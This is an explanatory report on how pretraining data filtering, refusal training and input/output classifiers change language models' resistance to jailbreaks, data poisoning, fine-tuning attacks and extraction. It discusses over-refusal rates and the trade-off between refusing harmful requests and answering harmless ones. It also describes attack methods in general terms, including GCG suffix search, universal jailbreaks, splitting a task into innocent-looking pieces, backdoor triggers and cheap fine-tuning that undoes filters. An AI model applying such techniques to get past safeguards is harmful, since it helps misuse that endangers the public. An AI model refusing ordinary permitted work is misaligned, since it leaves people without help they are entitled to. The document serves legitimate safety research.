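# How content filtering and refusal training affect language model robustness to jailbreaks, poisoning and extraction

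## The safeguards, the attacks and how resistance is measured

A large language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what text comes next. People use them to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. A model can learn things that would help someone build a weapon or break into a network, so developers add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help. Pretraining data filtering removes chosen text before the model learns from it. Refusal training comes later and teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Input and output classifiers are separate models, or small detectors called probes, that screen prompts and answers and can block them.

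Attackers can jailbreak a model with prompts that get round its safeguards, poison it by planting examples in its training data, or use its answers to extract information the developer wanted to keep private. Robustness is how well the model resists these attacks. Developers usually build a safeguard with one attack in mind, and its effect on the others is not obvious. For example, a filter that keeps weapons knowledge out of a model might do nothing against planted data, and a model that readily refuses requests might still reveal a stranger's telephone number.

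### From web text to a blocked answer

If someone asks a model how to make a dangerous virus easier to grow in a laboratory, whether it gives a useful answer depends on choices the developer made at three stages.

The first stage is pretraining. The model processes the corpus as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that store what it has learned. For example, Beam, an open-weight model (anyone can download and modify its parameters), was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If the corpus contains virology papers, the model learns the answer to the question at this stage, which is the only one at which filtering acts.

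O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models from scratch on a corpus without text bearing on biological threats. In its strict form their filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a keyword list, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The resulting models knew little about the targeted biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering of this kind changes what a model knows and leaves its ability to read and reason untouched. (Filtering out toxic language aims instead at propensity, what a model tends to do.)

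Refusal training happens in the second stage, post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and a judge, usually another model, scores them. To create the fine-tuning examples, Reflection AI gave a model a written safety policy and a request, had it draft several answers, and discarded those that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. The company then removed the policy from the prompt before training, so that Beam would have to work out the right response without it. In the reinforcement stage, the judge passed a response to a harmful request if the model refused or pivoted to something safe, and passed a response to a harmless request only if the model answered.

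These safeguards change how likely a model is to help with a harmful request, but they leave dangerous knowledge, such as virology, in its weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which the company used to measure how well the model could run an automated influence campaign. The finished version refused those tasks.

At the third stage, deployment, classifiers check what passes between the user and the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an unusually clear example, because the two products have identical weights but different safeguards. When Fable's classifiers flag a request, most interfaces pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable performs almost exactly as Opus 4.8 does on cybersecurity tasks. Mythos, with safeguards off, built full working exploits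 in 245 of 250 trials against flaws in the Firefox browser. Because a classifier leaves the model itself unchanged, it protects only while every request has to pass through it, and it can't stop misuse of a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own machine.

### What the attacker can touch

Most attackers can change only the prompt. A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), defines it more exactly. Let $P$ be a harmful request that the model $M$ would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation $T$ to it, sends $T(P)$, and gets the response $R = M(T(P))$. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that $R$ fulfils the intent of $P$. The judge compares the response with the original request, not the disguised one, because the disguise may hide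 what the attacker wanted. For example, if the attacker disguises a harmful question about a virus as a request for a scene from a novel, and the model writes a harmless scene, the attack has failed even though the model complied with the disguised request.

A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read responses, while a white-box attacker also has the weights and can calculate which small changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely. Xu and colleagues leave out attackers who can retrain the model or tamper with its training data. They also sort defences into five types by stage, from screening the prompt to screening the answer, and none changes the pretraining corpus. Research on jailbreaks has mostly treated the model's knowledge as fixed.

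In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data to change what the model learns. This can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. Ordinary tests may miss a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger.

Attackers can also change the model's weights. A fine-tuning attack is further training meant to undo a model's safeguards, and nobody can stop people from trying it on an open-weight model. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers could consistently defeat earlier tamper-resistance methods for open models within several hundred training steps.

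The last group of attacks works through the model's answers. These attacks are called extraction, a term with two meanings that are easily confused. Training-data extraction gets a model to reproduce text it memorised in training, such as a private address or a page of a book. It harms whoever the text belongs to or describes, and one answer can be enough. Model extraction uses a model's answers to copy its parameters or abilities. It harms the developer and normally requires a great many answers. Attackers usually copy abilities by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation also has ordinary uses. For example, Reflection AI used it to merge two specialised versions of Beam into the final model. Because each answer collected to copy a model may be harmless on its own, refusal training has no obvious target.

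### Attack success rate and what it misses

The most common measure of resistance is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack produces the behaviour the attacker wants. This rate can mislead, as three imaginary systems show. A tester tries each system on 100 jailbreaks from a published list, 100 new jailbreaks written by a skilled attacker, and 100 harmless questions.

| Imaginary system | Listed jailbreaks that succeed | New jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless questions refused |
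|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B: learned to refuse the listed jailbreaks | 0 | 30 | 4 |
| C: had broader refusal training | 6 | 8 | 4 |

An attack success rate means little without a measure of over-refusal, which is declining or blocking harmless requests. The published list leaves over-refusal out. A and B both score perfectly on it and C comes last, but A is useless, and a program that replied "no" to every message would score just as well.

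The problem with B is that its list of attacks was fixed. A real attacker can use every attack on such a list and add others, so the share of harmful requests that the list unlocks is a lower bound on the share that some available attack can unlock, provided that the judge counts correctly. A fixed list can also favour one model over another for accidental reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a fixed set of jailbreaks that the company used automated attackers to write against GPT models, and it warns that the company's older models do badly partly because the prompts were built to beat them. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data for Astra, so they at least test whether its refusals carry over to new attacks.

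OpenAI also ran attackers that read the model's replies and change their approach over several turns. In that test, the model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n*. This is much stricter than scoring single attempts, because an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Both tests left out the classifiers that OpenAI runs in production, so they measure how well the model itself refuses, not how hard the product is to break.

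A success rate also counts all successes equally. Xu and colleagues argue that an attack with a high rate may not succeed again when rerun, and that two attacks with similar rates may exploit quite different weaknesses and need different defences. The rate doesn't measure what the attacker gained, either. On a draft severity scale from Anthropic, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, when nobody else could find it, would rank as serious, but the same jailbreak would rank at zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

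The severity of a jailbreak also depends on its breadth. A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. In its threat model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic assumes that an attacker would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. A universal jailbreak saves the attacker from inventing a new trick for each question, which would take a long time and carry many chances of getting caught. Developers therefore often care more about whether a universal jailbreak exists than about whether any jailbreak does.

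Successful attacks on the strongest systems are rare, so testers report the hours or queries they spent instead of success rates. This testing is called red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Anthropic reports that one contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak. In four sessions, the testers did end up with a working exploit by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces and getting a weaker model to supply the critical steps. Anthropic does not count those sessions as failures of the safeguard, though that depends on how failure is defined. Hours are also a rough measure, because the result depends on who the testers were and what they already knew, and it does not predict whether further testing would find a universal jailbreak.

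Over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, is measured separately. On Reflection AI's tests, Beam refuses or pivots on 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. Improving one figure tends to worsen the other. During reinforcement learning, the safety-trained version of Beam got 8.3% better at refusing harmful requests, in relative terms, and 10.5% worse at answering harmless ones. Classifiers involve the same trade-off. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming for universal jailbreaks but blocked far too much, and a later version that raised refusals by only 0.38%. The evidence that the later version is comparably robust comes from synthetic tests, not from repeated human red-teaming. With Fable, Anthropic deliberately accepted more over-refusal by widening its "safety margin", a band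 of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution.

### What developers filter in 2026

Beam's report is among the more detailed on training data. Reflection AI removed duplicate and near-duplicate text, partly to make memorisation less likely, filtered out sexual content, and scrubbed sensitive personal information. Removing near-duplicates cut the English web text from 111 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion, and quality filters cut it further to 9.7 trillion. The report gives no figures for the removal of personal data or sexual content, and includes no test of how removing them affected the finished model.

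Weapons knowledge is not on the list. The company writes that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. Beam's results are consistent with this gap. It scored 61% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models. A score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert. No unfiltered Beam exists to show how much pathogen knowledge the filters removed, but a good deal remained.

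Other developers disclose less. The GPT-6 Astra card has one sentence on filtering, and personal information is the only target it mentions. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI also mentioned classifiers against harmful and sexual material. According to its privacy material, OpenAI excludes sites that collect personal data, removes duplicates, and masks the remaining personal data with its own tool. Both 2026 Anthropic cards list the methods as "deduplication and classification" but don't specify what material the classification targets. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists pornographic and violent content and child sexual abuse material as targets. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the previous model's card for information on training data.

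The European Union's AI Act now requires developers to publish summaries of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists keyword rules, hash-matching (comparing files with fingerprints of known illegal ones) and classifiers among the methods the company may use against illegal material. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers the same subject in one sentence. Neither gives an amount removed, an error rate or a comparison with an unfiltered model, so outsiders cannot tell from these documents whether filtering made either model harder to attack.

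### The question in testable form

To test whether a safeguard raises or lowers the success of each attack, a researcher needs two systems that differ only in that safeguard, and an attacker with the same access and budget against both. The attacker must be free to adapt to the safeguard, or the result is only a lower bound on the attack's success. The researcher must also report over-refusal beside the attack success rate, because otherwise a system that refuses every request would score best.

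Comparing one released model with its successor does not meet this standard. GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two differ in data, training and general ability, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each change contributed. Classifiers are easy to test because a developer can switch them off and run the same attack on the same weights. Filtering is harder to test because each comparison needs another pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues did this with filtered and unfiltered models that shared one architecture and were trained on 550 billion tokens each, repeating part of the filtered corpora to make up the difference. Those models have 6.9 billion parameters, compared with Beam's 501 billion.

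## Removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining data

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review of research on downloadable models, cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining. If that is right, a developer who wants a model to lack some piece of knowledge has to remove it from the pretraining data. The filter must find the dangerous text among hundreds of millions of documents without removing much useful text. The filtered model must then withstand attackers who try to supply the missing knowledge.

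### A keyword list and a text classifier

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from 24,453 scientific papers that accompany WMDP, a public benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. The papers cover subjects close to biological weapons but are fairly harmless, so researchers use them as a proxy. The team used a language model to extract scientific terms that seldom appear in ordinary text from papers in this set. They then used a simple program to search every document in the corpus for those terms, and kept documents with fewer than two of them without further checks.

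Many of the flagged documents are false alarms. A newspaper report on an influenza outbreak, for example, could easily contain two of the terms. The full version of the filter therefore sends flagged documents to a text classifier, a small model that estimates how likely each document is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The researchers trained this classifier on about 198,000 documents. Nearly all of the examples labelled by experts were scientific papers, but the same knowledge could appear online in a lecture or an exam, so the researchers also had a model rewrite papers in those forms. Building and running the whole filter took 0.83% as much computation as training one model.

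The strong filter did not use the classifier and removed every flagged document. This took out 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase, which used more instructive and specialised text. A weaker filter used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents there. The amount removed depends heavily on the classifier's threshold. In one version with a much more permissive threshold, the filter removed only 0.94% of the main corpus.

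### What the filtered models no longer knew

WMDP's biology test uses multiple-choice questions with four options to measure factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to build a weapon. Guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can beat chance without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a cloze format, in which the model never sees the options side by side. They measured how probable the model found each answer on its own and counted the most probable as its choice. Guessing scores 25% in this format too.

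| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The strong filter reduced the model's accuracy to chance on the cloze questions, but removed only about two-fifths of its margin above chance on the multiple-choice questions. Some of the remaining margin may come from test-taking skill, because a model that sees all the options can rule some out without knowing the subject.

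The claim that filtering did not reduce unrelated abilities is based on the last column. The strong filter lowered the average by about half a point, and the weaker one raised it by almost two. Removing biology papers should not make a model better at common sense or reading stories, so much of that gain is probably noise, and noise of that size could mask a real loss of about a point.

### Circuit breaking as a rival and a partner

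Developers could avoid the expense of a new pretraining run if they could disable dangerous knowledge in a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, the method of this kind that had best resisted tampering in earlier tests. As a model reads, each of its layers produces activations, lists of numbers that hold its intermediate results. Circuit breaking adds a small set of new weights at several layers and trains them to change the activations on dangerous text but not on harmless text. Let $h$ be the original model's activation at some layer, and $h'$ the activation with the new weights in place. On harmless text, $h'$ should stay close to $h$. On dangerous text, $h'$ should be orthogonal to $h$ ($h \cdot h' = 0$), so that it points in an unrelated direction and should be useless to later layers. The researchers also tested a hardened version, trained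 while an adversary disturbed the activations to bring the unwanted knowledge back.

Neither filtering nor circuit breaking was consistently better against attacks that leave the weights unchanged. Circuit breaking was better at resisting a few-shot attack, in which the attacker puts 16 questions with correct answers before the real one. Filtering did better on average against a string of text that an automated search had found to work across many questions. In latent-space attacks, someone with the weights alters the activations directly while the model runs. Against these, the hardened form of circuit breaking did better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did better on cloze questions. A model with both safeguards resisted the few-shot and latent-space attacks better than a model with only one.

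The methods differed most when the attacker supplied the facts. The researchers had a model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each easy to answer with the abstract and hard without it. When the prompt included the abstract, filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breaking did not. Circuit breaking damages a model's ability to process the subject at all, while filtering leaves that ability intact.

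O'Brien and colleagues observe that anyone who can give a model a search tool could use the tool themselves, so the model may add little. This is a fair point about looking up single facts, but it is weaker for a capable model that can compare twenty papers and turn them into a plan, which an untrained reader may not manage. A filtered model's ability to use retrieved information could also help a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could connect the model to a restricted database for trusted users.

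### Fine-tuning, and what it costs the attacker

Circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the weights, and further training easily makes it accessible again. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles, without trying to teach them biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology test did not change. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models for harmless purposes, and could undo circuit breaking by accident.

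In the adversarial version of the attack, the team trained the models on the WMDP papers themselves for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as those with post-training safeguards. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe this delay as the amount of training needed to recover what the filter had removed. No safeguard or combination of safeguards worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and put the relevant passage in the prompt.

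The natural explanation for the delay is that an attacker has to teach a filtered model facts it never learned, whereas a model with circuit breaking still has the knowledge and the attacker only has to restore access to it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that missing information fully explains these particular models' slow recovery, and concludes that removing information does not guarantee resistance.

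The attack is also cheap. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter costs less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. They hope the difficulty of obtaining suitable data will limit attackers instead. The WMDP papers and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous text would probably take more expertise to assemble.

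How much this helps depends on which knowledge is removed. The $200,000 also paid for test questions, which an attacker does not need, and the papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. An attacker would mainly have to recognise the right papers, which is hard for a novice but much easier for a trained biologist. The argument is stronger for knowledge that exists only in unpublished work or in the habits of experienced laboratory staff, though a web corpus would contain little of that to filter. O'Brien and colleagues say the relationship between the effort of building such a dataset and the success of the attack is poorly understood. They did not release the documents their filter removed.

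The models also limit what the experiment can show. They were not trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation, so the researchers could test whether they recalled facts but not whether they could guide someone through a procedure. They were also weaker than other open models of similar size.

### Removing words instead of documents

A long, otherwise harmless document can contain one sentence that teaches something dangerous. Models can learn from such short passages, as when GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages. A filter that works on whole documents must either discard the harmless text too or keep the dangerous sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026) avoided this choice in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by filtering individual tokens.

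The token-filtering experiments used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because small models know too little about weapons for filtering to make a measurable difference. Biology was the related subject to preserve. A classifier has to judge each token in context, since "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security. A model in ordinary pretraining learns from its errors on every token, and token filtering changes this in one of two ways. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the text but ignores the model's errors on them. Removal ignores those errors too, and also replaces each medical token with a placeholder.

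Suppose the classifier marks "insert the catheter" as medical in the sentence "The nurse will insert the catheter before noon". Under loss masking, the model is not trained to predict those three words, but it still reads them when it predicts "before noon", so it may learn something about them. Under removal, placeholders replace the three words, so the model learns nothing about catheters from the sentence and has to predict "before noon" without them.

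The main result is a "compute slowdown". It builds on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. Let $L_0(C)$ be the loss on medical text of an unfiltered model trained with an amount of computation $C$, and let $L_f(C)$ be the loss of a filtered model trained with the same amount. Find the smaller amount $C'$ at which the unfiltered model would do equally badly:

$$L_0(C') = L_f(C).$$

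The slowdown is $C/C'$. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, meaning that the filtered models predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30.

Such ratios make the differences look larger than they would on other scales, because loss falls very slowly as computation grows. If loss were proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, for instance, a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss about 56% higher, and a slowdown of 30 would mean one about 19% higher. The effect still shows up in behaviour. Filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical examination questions and about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects, with a slight drop in biology for token filtering. In free answers, one described bone cysts as "a type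 of bacteria". (Token removal did not stop the models learning to refuse medical questions.)

The slowdown also grew with model size. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend for document filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the filtered models grew, they fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects but stayed close on the others. With filtering, a developer who wants to offer a model with virology knowledge to vaccine researchers but not to the public needs two pretraining runs. To avoid this, Roland and colleagues trained a single model with a separate module for each sensitive subject, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering. For five combinations of subjects, training this one model cost a fifth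 as much as training five filtered models.

Inaccurate labels limit how well filtering works. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by removing more text, but the model then learned everything else somewhat less well.

### How much text undoes a filter

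The 7,000-fold slowdown describes learning medicine from a corpus with almost no medicine in it. An attacker can use medical papers instead, and so does not necessarily need 7,000 times as much computation. Rathi and Radford therefore also counted the fine-tuning tokens that each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical text. For comparison, they used RMU, a leading method of unlearning, which attempts to remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. RMU trains the model so that its activations on the unwanted subject move towards a random direction.

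At 1.8 billion parameters, attacking the model trained with token removal took 13 times as many tokens as attacking the unlearned model. The ratio was three for loss masking and only 1.5 for document filtering. This advantage for document filtering is much smaller than the tenfold advantage over circuit breaking that O'Brien and colleagues reported.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the comparison and added their own method. They removed the most medical fifth of the corpus. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting them. The table shows how much medical text an attacker needed to match the unfiltered model's loss, for models with about a billion parameters.

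| Safeguard | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token removal | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with active suppression | 2.09 million | 20 |

Active suppression was clearly the best of the four and did little harm to other subjects, but the token budgets were small, as Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, and two million is 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens.

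Filtering withstood 300 million tokens of further training in one experiment but only 100,000 in another. The models differ in size and length of training, but much of the gap probably comes from how each experiment measured recovery. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and phrasing, which takes relatively little text. Answering the WMDP questions requires particular facts, and a model may need to train on far more text before it encounters them. Those facts matter more for judging misuse, so the smaller token counts probably overstate how easily an attacker could recover something useful. A figure for resistance is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows what counted as recovery.

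Adding more aggressive measures to filtering does not always help. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach their models false biology by training them on papers that another model had rewritten with errors. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that even incorrect text about biology helped the models guess.

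### Viral proteins and weapons text

Protein language models offer a test of filtering outside ordinary text. They learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will change a protein. Developers have already filtered the training data of biological models for safety. Evo 2, an open DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

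Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and others without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged, and the effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for non-viral mutations. Most of the loss was on retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models had learned best, and the researchers could not show a clear effect for the other viral families. A filter might therefore look effective on average but have little effect on what models learn about the viruses that worry people most.

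Fine-tuning on the removed proteins largely undid the filter, restoring nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time even on the largest model. Attackers can find most of the relevant sequences in public databases. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports a similar problem in Evo 2, where harmful knowledge may persist after filtering and common techniques can recover it. More encouragingly, Maiwald and colleagues found that models that had not seen a viral family did not learn it well from other families, so restricting access to the sequences themselves could work where filtering alone fails.

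The amount of training needed to undo filtering changed with model size in different directions across the studies. In the protein models it rose with size, because filtering opened a wider gap in larger models, which outweighed their faster learning. In the medical experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell slightly as the models grew, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million. Neither trend can be safely extrapolated to models hundreds of times larger.

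In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because it counts only the margin above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. By the same calculation, the strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues achieved a 42% reduction on multiple-choice questions. The unfiltered model in Anthropic's trial had so little of this knowledge that there was not much to remove, which makes the result hard to extend to the company's products.

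In the trial, Chen and colleagues compared six classifiers on artificial documents, and the best was a large model given written instructions describing harmful content. But when they added it as a second check on real pretraining data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions. A smaller classifier trained on labelled examples worked better alone. A classifier's score on a tidy test set is therefore a poor guide to how well it will filter the web. They found no significant loss on harmless tests at their chosen threshold, and left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

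There is little evidence from released models. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model released that year. In the same article, Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, says that the large companies "don't really tell you anything" about their pretraining.

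### What else a model may lose

Studies of filtering generally report little or no harm to other abilities, but separate research suggests that this may depend on how much computation the developer has. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied quality filters, which remove web text that looks like junk. They trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, either whole or after applying one of five standard filters. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained on it for long enough. Large models even gained from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order.

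Mohri and colleagues project that the complete archive would overtake a standard filtered version only at around $10^{30}$ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. Their result doesn't directly contradict the safety studies, because they measured how well models predict general text, while a safety filter is meant to make a model worse at something. But the result does make "no lost ability" harder to accept as a general rule. If large models can learn from shuffled junk, they probably lose something when a filter removes one document in twelve, many of them scientific, and the standard tests may be too coarse to detect the loss.

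The ability to learn from a few examples could also make filtering less effective, since every filter misses some documents. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the benefits of filtering grew with model size, but they warn that these benefits might shrink once models can learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip through. If developers train on more of the raw web, as the findings on quality filters would encourage them to do, there will also be more text in which such examples can go unnoticed. The largest filtered language model of known size in these studies has 6.9 billion parameters, which is too small to show whether the benefits will shrink.

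## Removing toxic and harmful text from pretraining data

Developers filtered offensive language out of pretraining data long before they tried to filter out weapons knowledge. The original version of C4, a widely used collection of web pages, excluded every page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities. Later filters used classifiers that score how profane, insulting or threatening a text is. These filters target a model's propensity to produce abuse or go along with harmful requests, and developers don't mind if the model knows what abuse looks like.

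Several research groups have found that removing toxic and harmful text from pretraining data can make a model easier to misuse. They tested models with fewer than two billion parameters, and much of their evidence concerns toxic language or later fine-tuning rather than jailbreak prompts.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how toxicity filters affect language models. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, some of which differed only in how strictly toxic documents had been filtered out. They scored documents from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a service trained on people's ratings of online comments. The most lenient filter removed documents scoring above 0.95, and the strictest removed those above 0.3. Filtering made the models produce less toxic text, but it also made them worse at recognising toxic text and at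 answering questions in general. Part of this decline may come from removing good writing along with the abuse, since documents with high toxicity scores were of higher quality than those with low scores. Books were the most toxic source.

### Why a rare concept may be hard to control

The poorer recognition of toxic text matters for safety because a model with only a vague concept of abuse may be harder to train to avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a mechanism for this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. Models seem to represent many concepts as directions in their activations. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues suspected that a concept rarely seen in training ends up sharing its direction with more common ones.

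They measured this sharing as entanglement. Let $v_i$ be a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of concept $i$. The entanglement of that concept is its largest overlap with any other:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

It is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. The formula takes the absolute value because opposite directions interfere with each other as much as identical ones.

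Suppose a model has two dimensions for three concepts. If it spaces them evenly, 60 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If toxicity lies only 20 degrees from politics, its entanglement rises to 0.94. A developer who shifts the activations away from toxicity then also shifts them 94% as far away from politics, and the model gets worse at discussing politics.

Li and colleagues first tested the idea on a tiny model that had to fit 12 artificial patterns into four dimensions. When they made four of the patterns rare in the training data, those four were more entangled than the others. Their entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers restored the missing data.

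The team then pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Every version was trained on the same set of about 20 billion tokens from C4. The researchers added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%, in steps of five percentage points, and trained two models for each mixture. Because the amount of C4 text stayed fixed, the models with more 4chan text were also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens.

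To test whether the 4chan text gave the models a clearer concept of toxicity, Li and colleagues trained probes to tell toxic text from harmless text. Each probe used the activations of one attention head, a small component of the model. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan text than with none, and more heads reached high accuracy. This is indirect evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers measured entanglement only in the tiny model, not in the language models.

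### More toxic at first, easier to correct

Before any correction, the models pretrained on 4chan data produced more toxic text. Li and colleagues then tried to correct them with a prompt asking for respectful answers, steering, supervised fine-tuning, and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Steering shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity as the model generates text, and DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups.

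| Correction | Clean data | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

After every correction, the model trained on 4chan data was less toxic than the clean model. The steering results look the most impressive, but steering at the same nominal strength did more damage to the 4chan model. Strong steering raised its loss on ordinary text to 3.23, against 2.88 for the clean model. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one, since their losses are similar (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model is still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but the advantage disappears on a second set of prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

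The DPO results are more convincing because preference training is closer to what developers do in practice, and here it left the two models with almost the same loss. On the second set of prompts, toxicity after DPO was 29.7 for the clean model and 13.0 for the one with 10% 4chan text. But with 20% 4chan text, both toxicity scores were higher than with 10%.

Toxic language is only one kind of misuse, so the researchers also ran a jailbreak test on 200 harmful requests using GCG. This automated search uses a model's weights to find a string of text that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. The table shows the attack success rate.

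| Pretraining data | No steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 80% | 46% |
| 10% 4chan text | 82% | 38.5% |

Without steering, the 4chan text made no real difference. With steering, the attack succeeded on 92 requests against the clean model and 77 against the other, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{200} + \frac{0.385 \times 0.615}{200}} \approx 0.049,$$

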